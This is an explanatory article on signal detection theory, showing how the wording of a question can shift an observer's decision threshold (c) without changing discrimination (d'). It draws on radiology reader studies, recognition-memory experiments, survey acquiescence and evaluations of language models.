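# How question framing shifts a model's decision threshold in classification and judgment tasks

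## What separates a decision threshold from the ability to discriminate?

Question framing, in a classification or judgment task, is the choice of which way round to ask about a case. Suppose a chest X-ray shows either a nodule, a small round spot on the lung that may be an early cancer, or nothing abnormal. A radiologist or an image model might answer a presence question, "Is there a nodule?", or an absence question, "Is this film clear?" A "yes" means there is a nodule in the first case and no nodule in the second. An observer who always knew whether there was a nodule would answer the two questions consistently, but observers who are unsure can contradict themselves, for example by answering "no" to both questions about one film.

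Such a contradiction has several possible causes. The wording may change how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a nodule. It may make the observer worse at telling the two kinds of film apart. Or the observer may misread the question and answer its opposite. A badly placed threshold only needs adjusting, while poor discrimination needs better training or images. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and perception researchers developed in the early 1950s, offers a way to tell these causes apart.

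Framing in this sense differs from the gain-loss framing of risky choices in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In that study, describing the same programme by the lives it saves or by the lives it loses can reverse people's preference between a sure outcome and a gamble. Neither choice is factually wrong.

### Recoding the answers

To compare the two questions, an evaluator must first recode each answer as "nodule reported" or "nodule not reported". A "yes" to the presence question and a "no" to the absence question both count as reporting the nodule. Recoding loses nothing, because the response labels do not matter as long as the observer is trying to tell two states of the world apart, as Wixted (2026) explains in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*.

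There are then four possible outcomes. On a film with a nodule, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. On a clear film, reporting a nodule is a false alarm and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of nodule films on which the observer reports a nodule, called sensitivity in medicine. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of clear films on which the observer reports one. H and FA determine the other two rates, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate, called specificity in medicine, is 1 − FA.

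Measuring the ability to discriminate requires a test with both positive and negative cases. Wixted gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. An amnesic who says "yes" to every face would get the same perfect score. The test can distinguish the two people only if it also includes faces that were not on the list.

### Evidence and threshold

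The theory assumes that each film gives the observer some amount of evidence for a nodule, from very weak to very strong. Nodule films give more evidence on average, but the amount varies. A faint nodule behind a rib gives little evidence, while a clear film may give a lot if a blood vessel points toward the viewer. On a graph with evidence increasing from left to right, the clear films form one bell-shaped curve, and the nodule films form another that is further to the right but overlaps the first.

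Where the two curves overlap, no rule can be right every time. The observer has to choose an amount of evidence, called the criterion or decision threshold, and report a nodule whenever a film exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the area under the nodule curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share under the clear curve.

Moving the threshold to the left catches more nodules but also raises more false alarms, and moving it to the right lowers both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the observer can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate at once only if the curves overlap less. The observer's discrimination is how little the curves overlap. Psychologists usually call it sensitivity, which is confusing because in medicine that word means the hit rate.

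Radiologists encountered this problem before signal detection theory existed. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 Garland, in a presidential address to the Radiological Society of North America, noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and could not explain it. Part of the reason turned out to be that the radiologists had different thresholds.

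### How to calculate d' and c

Evidence inside an observer's head has no natural unit, so the theory measures it in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely values scatter around their average. The function z converts a proportion into this unit. On a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point that has a proportion p of the values below it. Half the values lie below the average, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lie below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

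Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", and the criterion c then follow from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Both formulas follow from placing the average of the clear films at 0, the average of the nodule films at d', and the threshold at t. The share of clear films above t is FA, so t = −z(FA). The share of nodule films above t is H, so the distance from their average to the threshold, t − d', equals −z(H). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d' = z(H) − z(FA). The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold, or t − d'/2, and substituting for t and d' gives the formula for c.

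A d' of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the films apart. A c of 0 puts the threshold at the midpoint, where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. The observer is reluctant to report a nodule when c is positive and ready to report one when c is negative. Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so their figures may not be directly comparable with those from other papers. Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, which is often untrue of real data.

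Plotting an observer's hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the observer never reports a nodule, to the top right, where the observer always does. The curve is a straight diagonal if the observer can't discriminate at all, and it bows further toward the top left as discrimination improves. A yes-or-no test shows only one point on the curve, the observer's operating point. An evaluator can get more points by asking for confidence ratings. A scale with six ratings gives five points.

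The area under the curve (AUC) is itself a measure of discrimination. It runs from 0.5 for an observer who is guessing to 1 for a perfect one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen nodule film gives stronger evidence of a nodule than a randomly chosen clear film. When the assumptions behind d' hold, the AUC equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d'/√2.

AUC does not measure the operating point. Cacioli (2026) applied the whole framework to three small language models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* and notes that two models with identical AUC can have very different criteria. An evaluator who reports only AUC would therefore miss a framing effect that shifts only the threshold, however many diagnoses it changed.

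### A worked example

Take an invented test with 200 films, 100 with a nodule and 100 without, and one observer who sees all of them twice.

On the presence question, the observer answers "yes" to 69 of the nodule films and 7 of the clear ones, so H = 0.69 and FA = 0.07. Their z values are 0.50 and −1.48, which give d' of about 1.97 and c of about +0.49.

On the absence question, the observer answers "yes, it is clear" to 7 of the nodule films and 69 of the clear ones. After recoding, the observer has reported a nodule on 93 of the nodule films and 31 of the clear ones, so H = 0.93 and FA = 0.31. d' is again about 1.97, but c is now about −0.49. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the theory with a nearly identical observer, whose hit rate is 0.9332 and false-alarm rate is 0.3085.

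The observer can tell the films apart as well as before, but the threshold has moved by almost one standard deviation, and the share of nodules missed has fallen from 31% to 7%. If each film gives the same evidence both times, the observer has reversed the earlier verdict on 48 of the 200 films, 24 of each kind.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on nodule films and the accuracy on clear films, is 0.81 both times. The AUC is also the same both times, at about 0.92, so neither measure shows that the question mattered.

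A weaker observer illustrates a real loss of ability. This observer reports a nodule on 69 of the nodule films and 31 of the clear ones, so d' is about 0.99, c is 0 and the AUC is about 0.76. The hit rate matches the stronger observer's on the presence question, and the false-alarm rate matches the stronger observer's on the absence question. Anyone who looked at only one of the two rates could therefore mistake the two observers for equals.

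In the example, the stronger observer answers "yes" to 76 films under each question, so its threshold may not have changed at all, and it may merely dislike the word "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), who measured d' and c in language models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, warn that a measured criterion includes any bias in how the observer responds, such as a preference for "yes" or "no". A shift in c shows that the effect lies in how the observer responds, but identifying which bias is responsible requires testing further wordings.

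### Three signatures of a framing effect

The numbers leave different traces depending on what the wording has done.

| Observer (invented) | H | FA | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence question | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | +0.49 | 0.81 |
| Absence question, threshold moved | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 0.81 |
| Absence question, discrimination lowered | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
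| Absence question, every answer inverted | 0.31 | 0.93 | −1.97 | −0.49 | 0.19 |

When only the criterion, c, moves, the operating point slides along a single ROC curve. The hit and false-alarm rates rise or fall together, while d' and AUC stay the same. Instructions can shift people's criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to distinguish guilty from innocent defendants. In the standard theory, as Cacioli sets it out, changing rewards and penalties also shifts only c, whereas degrading the stimulus lowers only d'.

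**Lower discrimination** moves the operating point to a curve nearer the diagonal. A question that is hard to parse might have this effect if it left the observer with noisier evidence. In the table, the hit rate stays the same while the false-alarm rate rises from 0.07 to 0.31, a pattern that no single threshold shift can produce. A lower hit rate combined with a higher false-alarm rate would be an even clearer sign of lower discrimination. When both rates move in the same direction, the change is hard to judge by eye, so the evaluator has to calculate d'.

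Suppose the absence question is "Is this film free of nodules?" and a model responds as if it had been asked "Are there nodules?". It answers "yes" to 69 nodule films and 7 clear ones, as before. But "yes" now means "clear", so after recoding, the model reports nodules on 31 nodule films and 93 clear ones. The d' is about −1.97 because the labels are swapped, although the model separates the films as well as before.

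Inversion is easy to mistake for a threshold shift from c alone. Swapping every answer reverses the sign of both d' and c, so c goes from +0.49 to −0.49, as it does in the real threshold shift. Looking at d' first is safer. A scoring script that doesn't recode the absence question also produces a negative d' from sensible answers, so the script is the first thing to check when d' is negative.

Partial inversion is harder to detect. If a model inverts a random half of its answers, both rates are 0.50 and d' is zero, as they would be for an observer with no discrimination. Checking which films the model gets wrong can help distinguish the two cases. An observer with poor discrimination should make most of its mistakes on films with middling evidence, while one that ignores a negation will also get obvious films wrong.

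Negative d' can have causes other than the wording of the question. Stanislaw and Todorov list sampling error and "response confusion", their term for responding "yes" when one means "no". A misleading cue in the images can also cause it. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 vision-language models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. The hardest condition paired photographs of different animals that looked alike and photographs of the same animal that looked different. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d', from −0.932 to −0.091, as did a specialist matching system (−0.969). The question contained no negation for the models to ignore. They were going by general resemblance, which was misleading on these pairs. To attribute an inversion to the question, one would want d' to be positive on the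 presence question and negative on the absence question for the same images.

One result on chest X-rays looks very much like inversion, although the study's design cannot confirm it. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked the medical model MedGemma-4B which of three options, such as "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis", was present on an X-ray. On 153 of 235 items, the model chose the "No" form of a finding that was present, and its overall accuracy was 31.49%. Replacing each of these answers with its positive counterpart raised accuracy to 96.60%.

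This test cannot distinguish a model that saw the findings but inverted its answers from one with a strong bias toward the word "No". A model that picked the "No" option every time, without looking at the film, would score 100% after the same replacement. Every item had the finding present, so there is no false-alarm rate and d' cannot be calculated. The result does show that the contradictions are common in this format.

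### Why accuracy cannot identify the cause

Suppose a change of wording lowers the stronger observer's balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.69. Any of three changes could produce that drop. Discrimination could fall, giving the hit and false-alarm rates of 0.69 and 0.31 from the table. The threshold could become so strict that the observer reports only 39 of the 100 nodules and 1 of the 100 clear films, with d' still about 2.0. Or the observer could invert roughly one answer in five, giving rates of about 0.62 and 0.24.

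Accuracy can also differ between observers who discriminate equally well. Wixted compares two people who both have a d' of 2.0 on a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and so is correct 84% of the time. The other is much more willing to say "old", with rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and is correct 74% of the time. Most readers would mistakenly say that the first has the better memory.

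The invented radiology example avoided this only because its two thresholds were equally far from the midpoint and half of the films had a nodule. If the rates stay the same but only 50 films in 1,000 have a nodule, which is closer to a screening programme, plain accuracy (the share of all films the observer gets right) is about 92% on the presence question and 70% on the absence question. The observer discriminates equally well on both questions, though the 22-point drop would look like a serious loss of ability. On the absence question, the observer finds 12 more nodules per 1,000 films but raises 228 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary follow-up scan, which d' and c don't measure.

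Equal accuracy can be just as misleading. Dong and colleagues looked at two language models on When2Call, a test of whether a model should call an outside tool such as a search function. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. To improve them, a developer would have to make Gemma call the tool more often and Phi less often.

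Accuracy can rise while measured discrimination falls. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested a vision-language model on photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of them unsafe. The model flagged 27.0% of the unsafe buildings and none of the others. Its d' was 1.521, so it had a fair amount of usable evidence, but its c was +1.354, an extremely strict threshold. Zhou then altered the model's internal activations along a direction associated with fear. The share of unsafe buildings flagged rose to 75.7%, c fell by 1.515, and d' fell by 0.493. These figures imply about 10 false alarms among the 28 other buildings, and a rise from 58% to 71% in accuracy at telling unsafe buildings from the others.

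The fall in d' is less certain than the shift in c. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value, and there were no false alarms at the start, so Zhou had to apply a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one case to the total. With one false alarm instead of none, the same correction would have put the starting d' at about 1.03, almost exactly its final value. The shift in c would still have been large, from above +1.1 to slightly below zero.

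## Does the wording of a question move people's thresholds?

Research on people supports two opposite predictions. A question might pull people toward the answer it names, so that people asked "Is there a nodule?" report more nodules than people asked "Is this film clear?" Psychologists call this pull confirmatory. Or the pull might be disconfirmatory, meaning that naming an answer makes people more careful about giving it, and the nodule question would then produce fewer reports of nodules.

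### Evidence for a pull toward the named answer

Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with a statement more or less regardless of its content, a tendency called acquiescence. In a classic example from the 1974 General Social Survey of American adults, researchers asked part of the sample whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, and 47.0% agreed. The rest were asked to choose whether men were better suited, women were, or both were equally suited, and 33.1% chose men. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) found nearly the same gap in 1982, 37.7% against 24.4%, although fewer people held the view by then.

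Some of that gap may not be due to acquiescence, because only the second version offered "equally suited" as an answer. But the gap was larger among less educated people, as we would expect if acquiescence contributed to it. In 1982 it was about 22 percentage points among people who had not finished twelve years of school and about 4 points among those who had gone beyond twelve. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that less educated and less informed people are more inclined to agree with statements, which is one reason to offer a choice between two statements instead.

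A cleaner test is to reverse the statement and change nothing else. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, did this with 53 questions in surveys in the United States and China. For instance, some respondents saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". The researchers then recoded the answers so that both versions measured belief in the same claim. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people appeared to believe the claim when they could endorse it by agreeing with the statement than when they had to disagree. One of the largest gaps was on whether the FBI director had alerted Congress in October 2016 to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server, which 64% endorsed in one version and 22% in the other. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect.

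Hill and Roberts suggest correcting for acquiescence by averaging the rates of belief from the two versions. Here the average is 43%, and acquiescence would account for 21 points in each direction. The average is the true rate only if acquiescence raises one version's rate as much as it lowers the other's, which they assumed and did not test.

Eyewitness research also found that mentioning something in a question can make people more likely to report it, although through a different mechanism. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a short film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. Fifty then answered questions that presupposed things not in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another fifty answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and the last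 fifty answered neither kind. A week later, all 150 answered the direct questions. The share of false "yes" answers was 29.2% among students who had earlier answered the presupposing questions, 15.6% among those who had answered the direct ones, and 8.4% among those who had answered neither. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

None of the objects was in the film, so these figures are false-alarm rates without matching hit rates. In another of Loftus's experiments, the object, a stop sign, was really there. Students were asked how fast a car was going either "when it ran the stop sign" or when it turned right. Later, 53% of the first group said they had seen the sign, compared with 35% of the second. A presupposition therefore seems to raise hits as well as false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

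Loftus offered another explanation, that the presupposed object becomes part of the memory. This is hard to distinguish from a threshold shift using signal detection theory. If a misleading question adds the same amount of evidence to every case, both bell curves move right by the same distance, and the hit and false-alarm rates are the same as if the threshold had moved left by that distance instead.

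### Why rewards suggest the opposite

The disconfirmatory prediction comes from experiments in which one answer carries both a reward and a penalty. Suppose a person in a memory test gains £1 for every correct "old" and loses £1 for every incorrect one, while "new" answers have no effect on the payment. People in this position become reluctant to say "old". They would rather give ten "old" answers and get 90% right than give twenty and get 65% right. Giving ten also earns them more, £8 rather than £6.

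Money alone doesn't fully explain the reluctance, though. An "old" answer has a positive expected payoff whenever the word is more likely old than new, and if half of the words are old, that puts the threshold at c = 0, where an unpaid person aiming for accuracy would put it anyway. To end up with a stricter threshold, people have to mind a wrong "old" more than they enjoy a right one. If they mind it k times as much, the best threshold is

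c = ln(k) / d'

For a person with a d' of 1.7 who minds errors twice as much, c would be about +0.41.

Rewards can also pull people toward an answer. In *Functional Interplay Between Posterior Parietal Cortex and Hippocampus*, researchers gave larger rewards for either correct "old" answers or correct "new" answers. Rewarding "old" more raised the hit rate for items studied once, and rewarding "new" more raised the correct-rejection rate. The hit rate for items studied three times showed no such change. We can therefore expect people to be cautious about a named answer only if naming it makes them worry about getting it wrong.

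### The experiments with "old?" and "new?"

Mill and O'Connor (2014) tested the two predictions against each other in *Question format shifts bias away from the emphasised response*. Participants studied a list of words and then judged whether each word in a longer list was old (studied) or new. Some words appeared below the question "old?" and others below "new?", and participants answered "yes" or "no". If the studied words are the target, "old?" is a presence question and "new?" is an absence question. After recoding, a positive c means reluctance to call a word old, whichever question was asked.

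Experiment 1, run online, included 90 people after the researchers excluded 25 non-native speakers and 5 people with very poor memory scores. Participants counted the syllables in 60 words, without being told to memorise them, and then judged those words mixed with 60 new ones. The two questions alternated unpredictably, and each applied to 30 old and 30 new words.

Discrimination was practically the same under both questions (p = 0.771). The criterion was higher under "old?", so people were less willing to call a word old when the question named that answer. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), with a conventionally small effect size (0.23).

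Experiment 2 took place in a laboratory, with 29 people and the same question throughout each block of trials. It also varied how well people remembered the words. In some blocks they had only checked whether each word was in capitals, which leaves a weak memory, and in others they had judged whether it was pleasant, which leaves a strong one. The criterion was again higher when the question was "old?" (p = 0.015).

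| Condition | c, "old?" | c, "new?" | d', "old?" | d', "new?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, syllable counting | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Experiment 2, weak memory | 0.26 | 0.07 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Experiment 2, strong memory | −0.09 | −0.13 | 2.83 | 2.57 |
| Experiment 3, keypress means "yes" | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Experiment 3, keypress means "no" | −0.07 | 0.08 | 1.26 | 1.18 |

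Mill and O'Connor expected the question's wording to matter less when memory was strong, since people with good evidence have less need of a strategy. The average shifts were consistent with this, at a significant 0.19 with weak memory (p = 0.005) and a non-significant 0.04 with strong memory (p = 0.487). But showing that memory strength matters requires a significant difference between the two shifts, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). With 29 people, the experiment may have been too small to establish whether memory strength matters.

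In Experiment 2, d' was also unexpectedly higher under "old?" than under "new?" across both kinds of block (2.10 against 1.92, p = 0.022). In the strong-memory blocks, people had slightly more hits under "old?" (92% against 91%) and fewer false alarms (11% against 14%). A shift in threshold alone could not produce both changes. Mill and O'Connor suggest that "old?" may prompt people to search for a specific recollection of having studied the word. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and d' did not differ between the questions in the other two experiments.

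### Caution about an answer, or a liking for "no"?

A simpler explanation fits the first two experiments just as well. People might have an answer-word preference, meaning that they favour one answer word whatever the question means. If they favour "no", they will call fewer words old when asked "old?" and fewer words new when asked "new?", even if the question's emphasis has no effect on them.

Mill and O'Connor designed Experiment 3, with another 29 people, to separate the two explanations. Each block had only one response key. In some blocks, pressing it meant "yes" and not pressing it meant "no", and in others the meanings were reversed. They reasoned that the emphasised answer would be the one expressed by pressing the key. For example, when the question was "new?" and the key meant "no", pressing it meant that the word was not new, so the emphasised answer was "old".

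The effect of wording on the criterion, c, depended on what the key meant. When the key meant "yes", c was higher under "old?" than under "new?" (p = 0.023), and when it meant "no", c was higher under "new?" (p = 0.010). In both cases people avoided the emphasised answer, and d' did not change. A general preference for "no" would not produce this reversal, because it would raise c under "old?" relative to "new?" whatever the key meant.

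The design allowed another explanation. The emphasised answer was always the one that needed a keypress, so people who were reluctant to press a key would have produced the same pattern. Reluctance to press can't explain the first two experiments, where both answers needed a response, and a preference for "no" can't explain the third. Explaining all three results without Mill and O'Connor's account would therefore require two separate habits. Their account is simpler, but no single experiment rules out both alternatives.

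### Do people protect the accuracy of the named answer?

Mill and O'Connor think the question sets a goal. On their account, "old?" suggests that "old" is the answer that matters, so people try to be right when they give it, even if they give it less often. They compare this to a witness at a police line-up, who hesitates to identify a suspect because doing so may lead to a prosecution. A guard checking guests at a restricted event may hesitate more to say that a face is unfamiliar, since that means stopping someone.

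As evidence, they measured what they call decision accuracy, the share of a person's "old" answers that are correct, and the same share for "new" answers. In their example, a person who says "old" 20 times and is right 15 times has a decision accuracy of 0.75. If the test contained 30 old words, the same person's hit rate would be 0.50. Decision accuracy is known as positive predictive value in medicine and precision in machine learning.

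In Experiment 1, "old" answers were more accurate when the question was "old?", and "new" answers were more accurate when it was "new?". The interaction was significant (p = 0.016), although neither difference was significant by itself. The same interaction appeared in the weak-memory blocks of Experiment 2 and in both versions of Experiment 3.

This is weaker evidence for a goal than it seems, because a stricter threshold automatically raises decision accuracy. In the previous section's invented example, the radiologist was correct in 69 of 76 nodule reports (91%) on the presence question, but in 93 of 124 (75%) on the absence question. The "clear" verdicts showed the reverse pattern, with 75% correct on the presence question and 91% on the absence question. Discrimination was the same on both questions, and the example included no assumptions about the radiologist's goals.

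An evaluator can use decision accuracy to see how a threshold shift affects someone who relies on the answers, but not why the threshold shifted. To find out why, one would have to manipulate the goal directly, for example by telling people which kind of error matters, and check whether the effect of the question disappears.

### How big is the shift?

In Experiment 1, the wording moved people's thresholds very little. People recognised 77% of the old words when asked "old?" and 79% when asked "new?", with false-alarm rates of 19% and 21%. Out of 100 old and 100 new words, that is about four fewer "old" answers when the question was "old?". The invented radiologist's criterion moved by 0.98, roughly sixteen times as far.

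The shift was largest in the weak-memory blocks of Experiment 2, where one wording gave a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, and the other gave 70% and 26%. The first wording therefore produced 13 fewer "old" answers per 200 words, which is enough to matter if the answers had consequences. By the formula for c above, people behaved as if a wrong answer of the named kind were about 13% worse than a right one was good. In Experiment 1, the figure was about 5%.

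Thresholds differ much more between people than between question wordings. In *Response bias in recognition memory as a cognitive trait*, Kantner and Lindsay (2012) gave 41 students two memory tests ten minutes apart. On a single test, the students' criteria ranged from −1.01 to 1.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and criteria on the two tests correlated at 0.67. A person's threshold is thus fairly stable, and you could usually predict it better from who answered than from which question they saw. Mill and O'Connor sensibly showed everyone both questions, because individual differences would have made a shift of 0.06 hard to detect between two separate groups.

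### Why the two directions need not conflict

People are drawn toward a named answer in surveys and away from it in memory tests. The most likely reason is that some wordings give people information about the answer and others don't.

Explicit cues clearly do. In many memory experiments, a cue tells people that the next word is probably old, and they become more willing to call it old. They are right to do so if the cue is reliable. When a proportion p of the cued words are old and all errors are equally bad, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is

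c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

If 70% of the cued words are old and d' is 1.7, the best c is about −0.50. Mill and O'Connor note in their review of that work that people usually move in this direction, but often not far enough. A bare "old?" above a list in which half the words are old leaves p at 0.5 and the best c at zero. Because the question gives no reason to say "old" more often, a weaker influence, such as caution about the named answer, can show.

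A leading question resembles the explicit cue. Someone who asks about "the children getting on the school bus" implies that there was a school bus, and a witness may reasonably believe them. In Loftus's experiment, far fewer people falsely reported seeing the same objects when the earlier question had only asked whether they were there. But the experiment measured answers a week later, and any effect of the bare questions was still toward "yes". It therefore supports the distinction but doesn't show a disconfirmatory bias.

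Acquiescence is harder to explain this way. A survey statement is not obviously more informative than the question "old?" in a memory test, and Hill and Roberts found a pull toward agreement even when they reversed the statement. Perhaps people who know nothing about a subject assume that a statement would not be in the survey unless there were some truth to it. Many of the largest effects were in China, on claims about the United States that respondents may never have heard before. A person in a memory test, by contrast, has at least some evidence about each word and sees each question dozens of times with both old and new words, so there is little left to learn from the question.

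Mill and O'Connor call their distinction between cues, leading questions and emphasis tentative. A direct test would keep the words and the response buttons the same and vary only how often "old?" appears above an old word. If the effect depends on how informative the question is, people should become more willing to say "old" as the question predicts the answer better, and the caution should appear only when the question doesn't predict the answer at all.

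## What do radiology reader studies show about instructions and thresholds?

People in the memory experiments judged lists of ordinary words, with little at stake. Radiologists have years of practice at a task in which both kinds of error can hurt a patient, so a change of instruction might not affect their judgments at all. Researchers have tried stronger interventions than rewording a question, telling radiologists what to look for, what sort of patients they were seeing and even how the case turned out, and have then compared the hits and false alarms.

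### How a reader study works

In a reader study, several radiologists interpret the same set of images, usually once under each condition. The researchers have to know which images contain the target, but this can be hard to establish. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray has nothing suspicious on it.

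As in the memory tests, testing the same people in both conditions keeps individual differences out of the comparison. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compared six examiners classifying ultrasound images of a salivary gland. Two of them had lower discrimination and were more willing to call a case malignant, though nobody had tried to influence their thresholds.

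Using the same readers in both conditions means that everyone sees every image twice. Readers may remember some of the images, or read differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Researchers therefore shuffle the images, leave a gap between the readings (two weeks in one of the studies below) and ideally have half the readers start with each condition.

Radiologists in reader studies often give confidence ratings, which supply the points of an ROC curve. In one chest X-ray experiment, a reader saw 33 abnormal and 31 normal films and gave each reported abnormality a confidence from 10% to 100%. Counting every report as a "yes" gives a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.13. Counting only reports with a confidence of at least 40% gives 0.55 and 0.06. Sensitivity (d') is about 1.6 both times, while the criterion (c) rises from +0.31 to +0.70, so the two points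 seem to lie on the same ROC curve.

When a study scores only the verdict on the whole film, a radiologist can miss a nodule in the right lung, report a harmless shadow in the left, and still be credited with a hit. Many studies therefore ask readers to mark the location of each suspected nodule, and count a nodule as found only if a mark falls close enough to it. The share of nodules found is the location sensitivity. One film can then produce a hit, a miss and a false alarm at once, as Wolfe points out, so ordinary d' does not apply.

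A common score for these studies is JAFROC, short for "jackknife alternative free-response ROC". "Free-response" means that readers may place as many marks as they like, each with a confidence rating. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen nodule gets a higher rating than the most confident false mark on a randomly chosen clear film. If the reader marked neither the nodule nor the clear film, the comparison is a tie and counts as half. A perfect reader scores 1, a reader who never marks anything scores 0.5, and a reader who keeps marking the wrong spots can score below 0.5. The "jackknife" recalculates the score with one film left out at a time to see how much the result depends on the particular films.

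Radiologists score lower when they must also locate the lesion correctly. *Radiologist Self-training* followed radiologists practising on sets of mammograms. In one group of 89 readings, average sensitivity was 0.745 for cancer cases and 0.635 for lesions. The average ROC area was 0.80 and the average JAFROC score was 0.68.

JAFROC also differs from AUC in that a change of threshold can alter it. Suppose a reader misses a nodule and leaves a clear film unmarked, so that the nodule and the clear film tie. If the reader becomes less strict and puts a weak mark on the clear film but still misses the nodule, the tie becomes a loss. A lower JAFROC score therefore doesn't prove poorer discrimination.

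### Looking for anything, or only for nodules

In *Reporting instructions significantly impact false positive rates when reading chest radiographs* (Robinson, Brennan and Mello-Thoms, 2016), ten experienced radiologists read 40 chest X-rays, 19 with a single nodule and 21 without. In one condition they were told to report any abnormality they saw, and in the other to report only nodules.

The narrow instruction led to more false positives, both on films that contained a nodule (P = 0.005) and on films that did not (P = 0.011). The number of nodules found did not change significantly. The JAFROC score fell (P = 0.006).

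Naming the nodule seems to have made radiologists readier to report one, whereas the question "old?" made Mill and O'Connor's participants slightly less ready to say "old". In his doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing pulmonary nodule detection on a postero-anterior chest radiograph*, Robinson attributes the effect to priming by the word "nodule". He also found that the false marks fell largely where radiologists tend to miss real lung cancers. This suggests that the readers were marking plausible shadows, as one would expect if they had become less strict, and not marking at random.

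But a lower threshold should also catch more nodules, and the radiologists didn't catch significantly more. Whether this counts against a threshold shift depends on how many extra nodules to expect. Robinson, Brennan and colleagues report on ten radiologists and 40 films that appear to be the same ones in *The impact of radiology expertise upon the localization of subtle pulmonary lesions*. Average sensitivity was 0.479 for the five chest specialists and 0.389 for the other five. Across all ten, that is about 8 of the 19 nodules per reader.

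Suppose each radiologist put a false mark on 4 of the 21 clear films when reporting freely. If the narrow instruction raised that to 5 films, a shift along a single bell-curve ROC would also lead each reader to find about one more nodule. If it raised the number to 7 films, each reader would find about three more. A study with ten readers could easily fail to detect an increase of one nodule per reader, but it would probably detect an increase of three.

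The fall in the JAFROC score is also evidence against a simple threshold shift, though weaker evidence than the P value alone would indicate. In the 7-film case, finding three more nodules would have raised the score by about 0.03, and finding none would have lowered it by about 0.04. The fall is therefore consistent with readers adding false marks and finding hardly any more nodules. It doesn't show that they had become worse at judging the shadows they looked at. Wolfe describes a classic scheme, based on eye tracking, in which observers never looked directly at roughly a third of the targets they missed. Radiologists can't mark a shadow they haven't noticed, whatever their threshold, so in a search task even a pure threshold shift can add many false marks and few true ones.

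False positives did increase, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much of the increase the instruction caused. *The patterns of false positive lesions for chest radiography observer performance* (Robinson, Brennan and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure for what looks like the same experiment. The radiologists always gave the open report first, speaking aloud, and then marked nodules on the same films. The narrow instruction therefore came with a second look at every film and a different way of answering. The radiologists may also have called a doubtful shadow something else in the spoken report, for example an old scar, whereas the nodule task offered no other label for it.

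### Telling radiologists what to expect

Asking radiologists to find nodules might lead them to expect some. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, manipulated that expectation directly. Twenty-two experienced radiologists each read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the X-rays were abnormal, but the number the radiologists were told varied. One group was told 9 for one reading and 15 for the other, another was told 15 and 22, and the last was told 15 for one reading and given no number for the other.

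The ROC analysis showed no significant effect of the stated number. Reed and colleagues took this as evidence that expectation doesn't alter experts' accuracy. That is a fair reading for discrimination, although with about seven radiologists in each group, the study could have missed a modest change. The result doesn't show whether the radiologists' thresholds moved, because even a large shift would leave the area under the ROC curve unchanged. By the formula in the previous section, a radiologist with a d' of 1.5 should set c at about +0.56 if they believe that 9 of the 30 films are abnormal, and at about −0.67 if they believe that 22 are.

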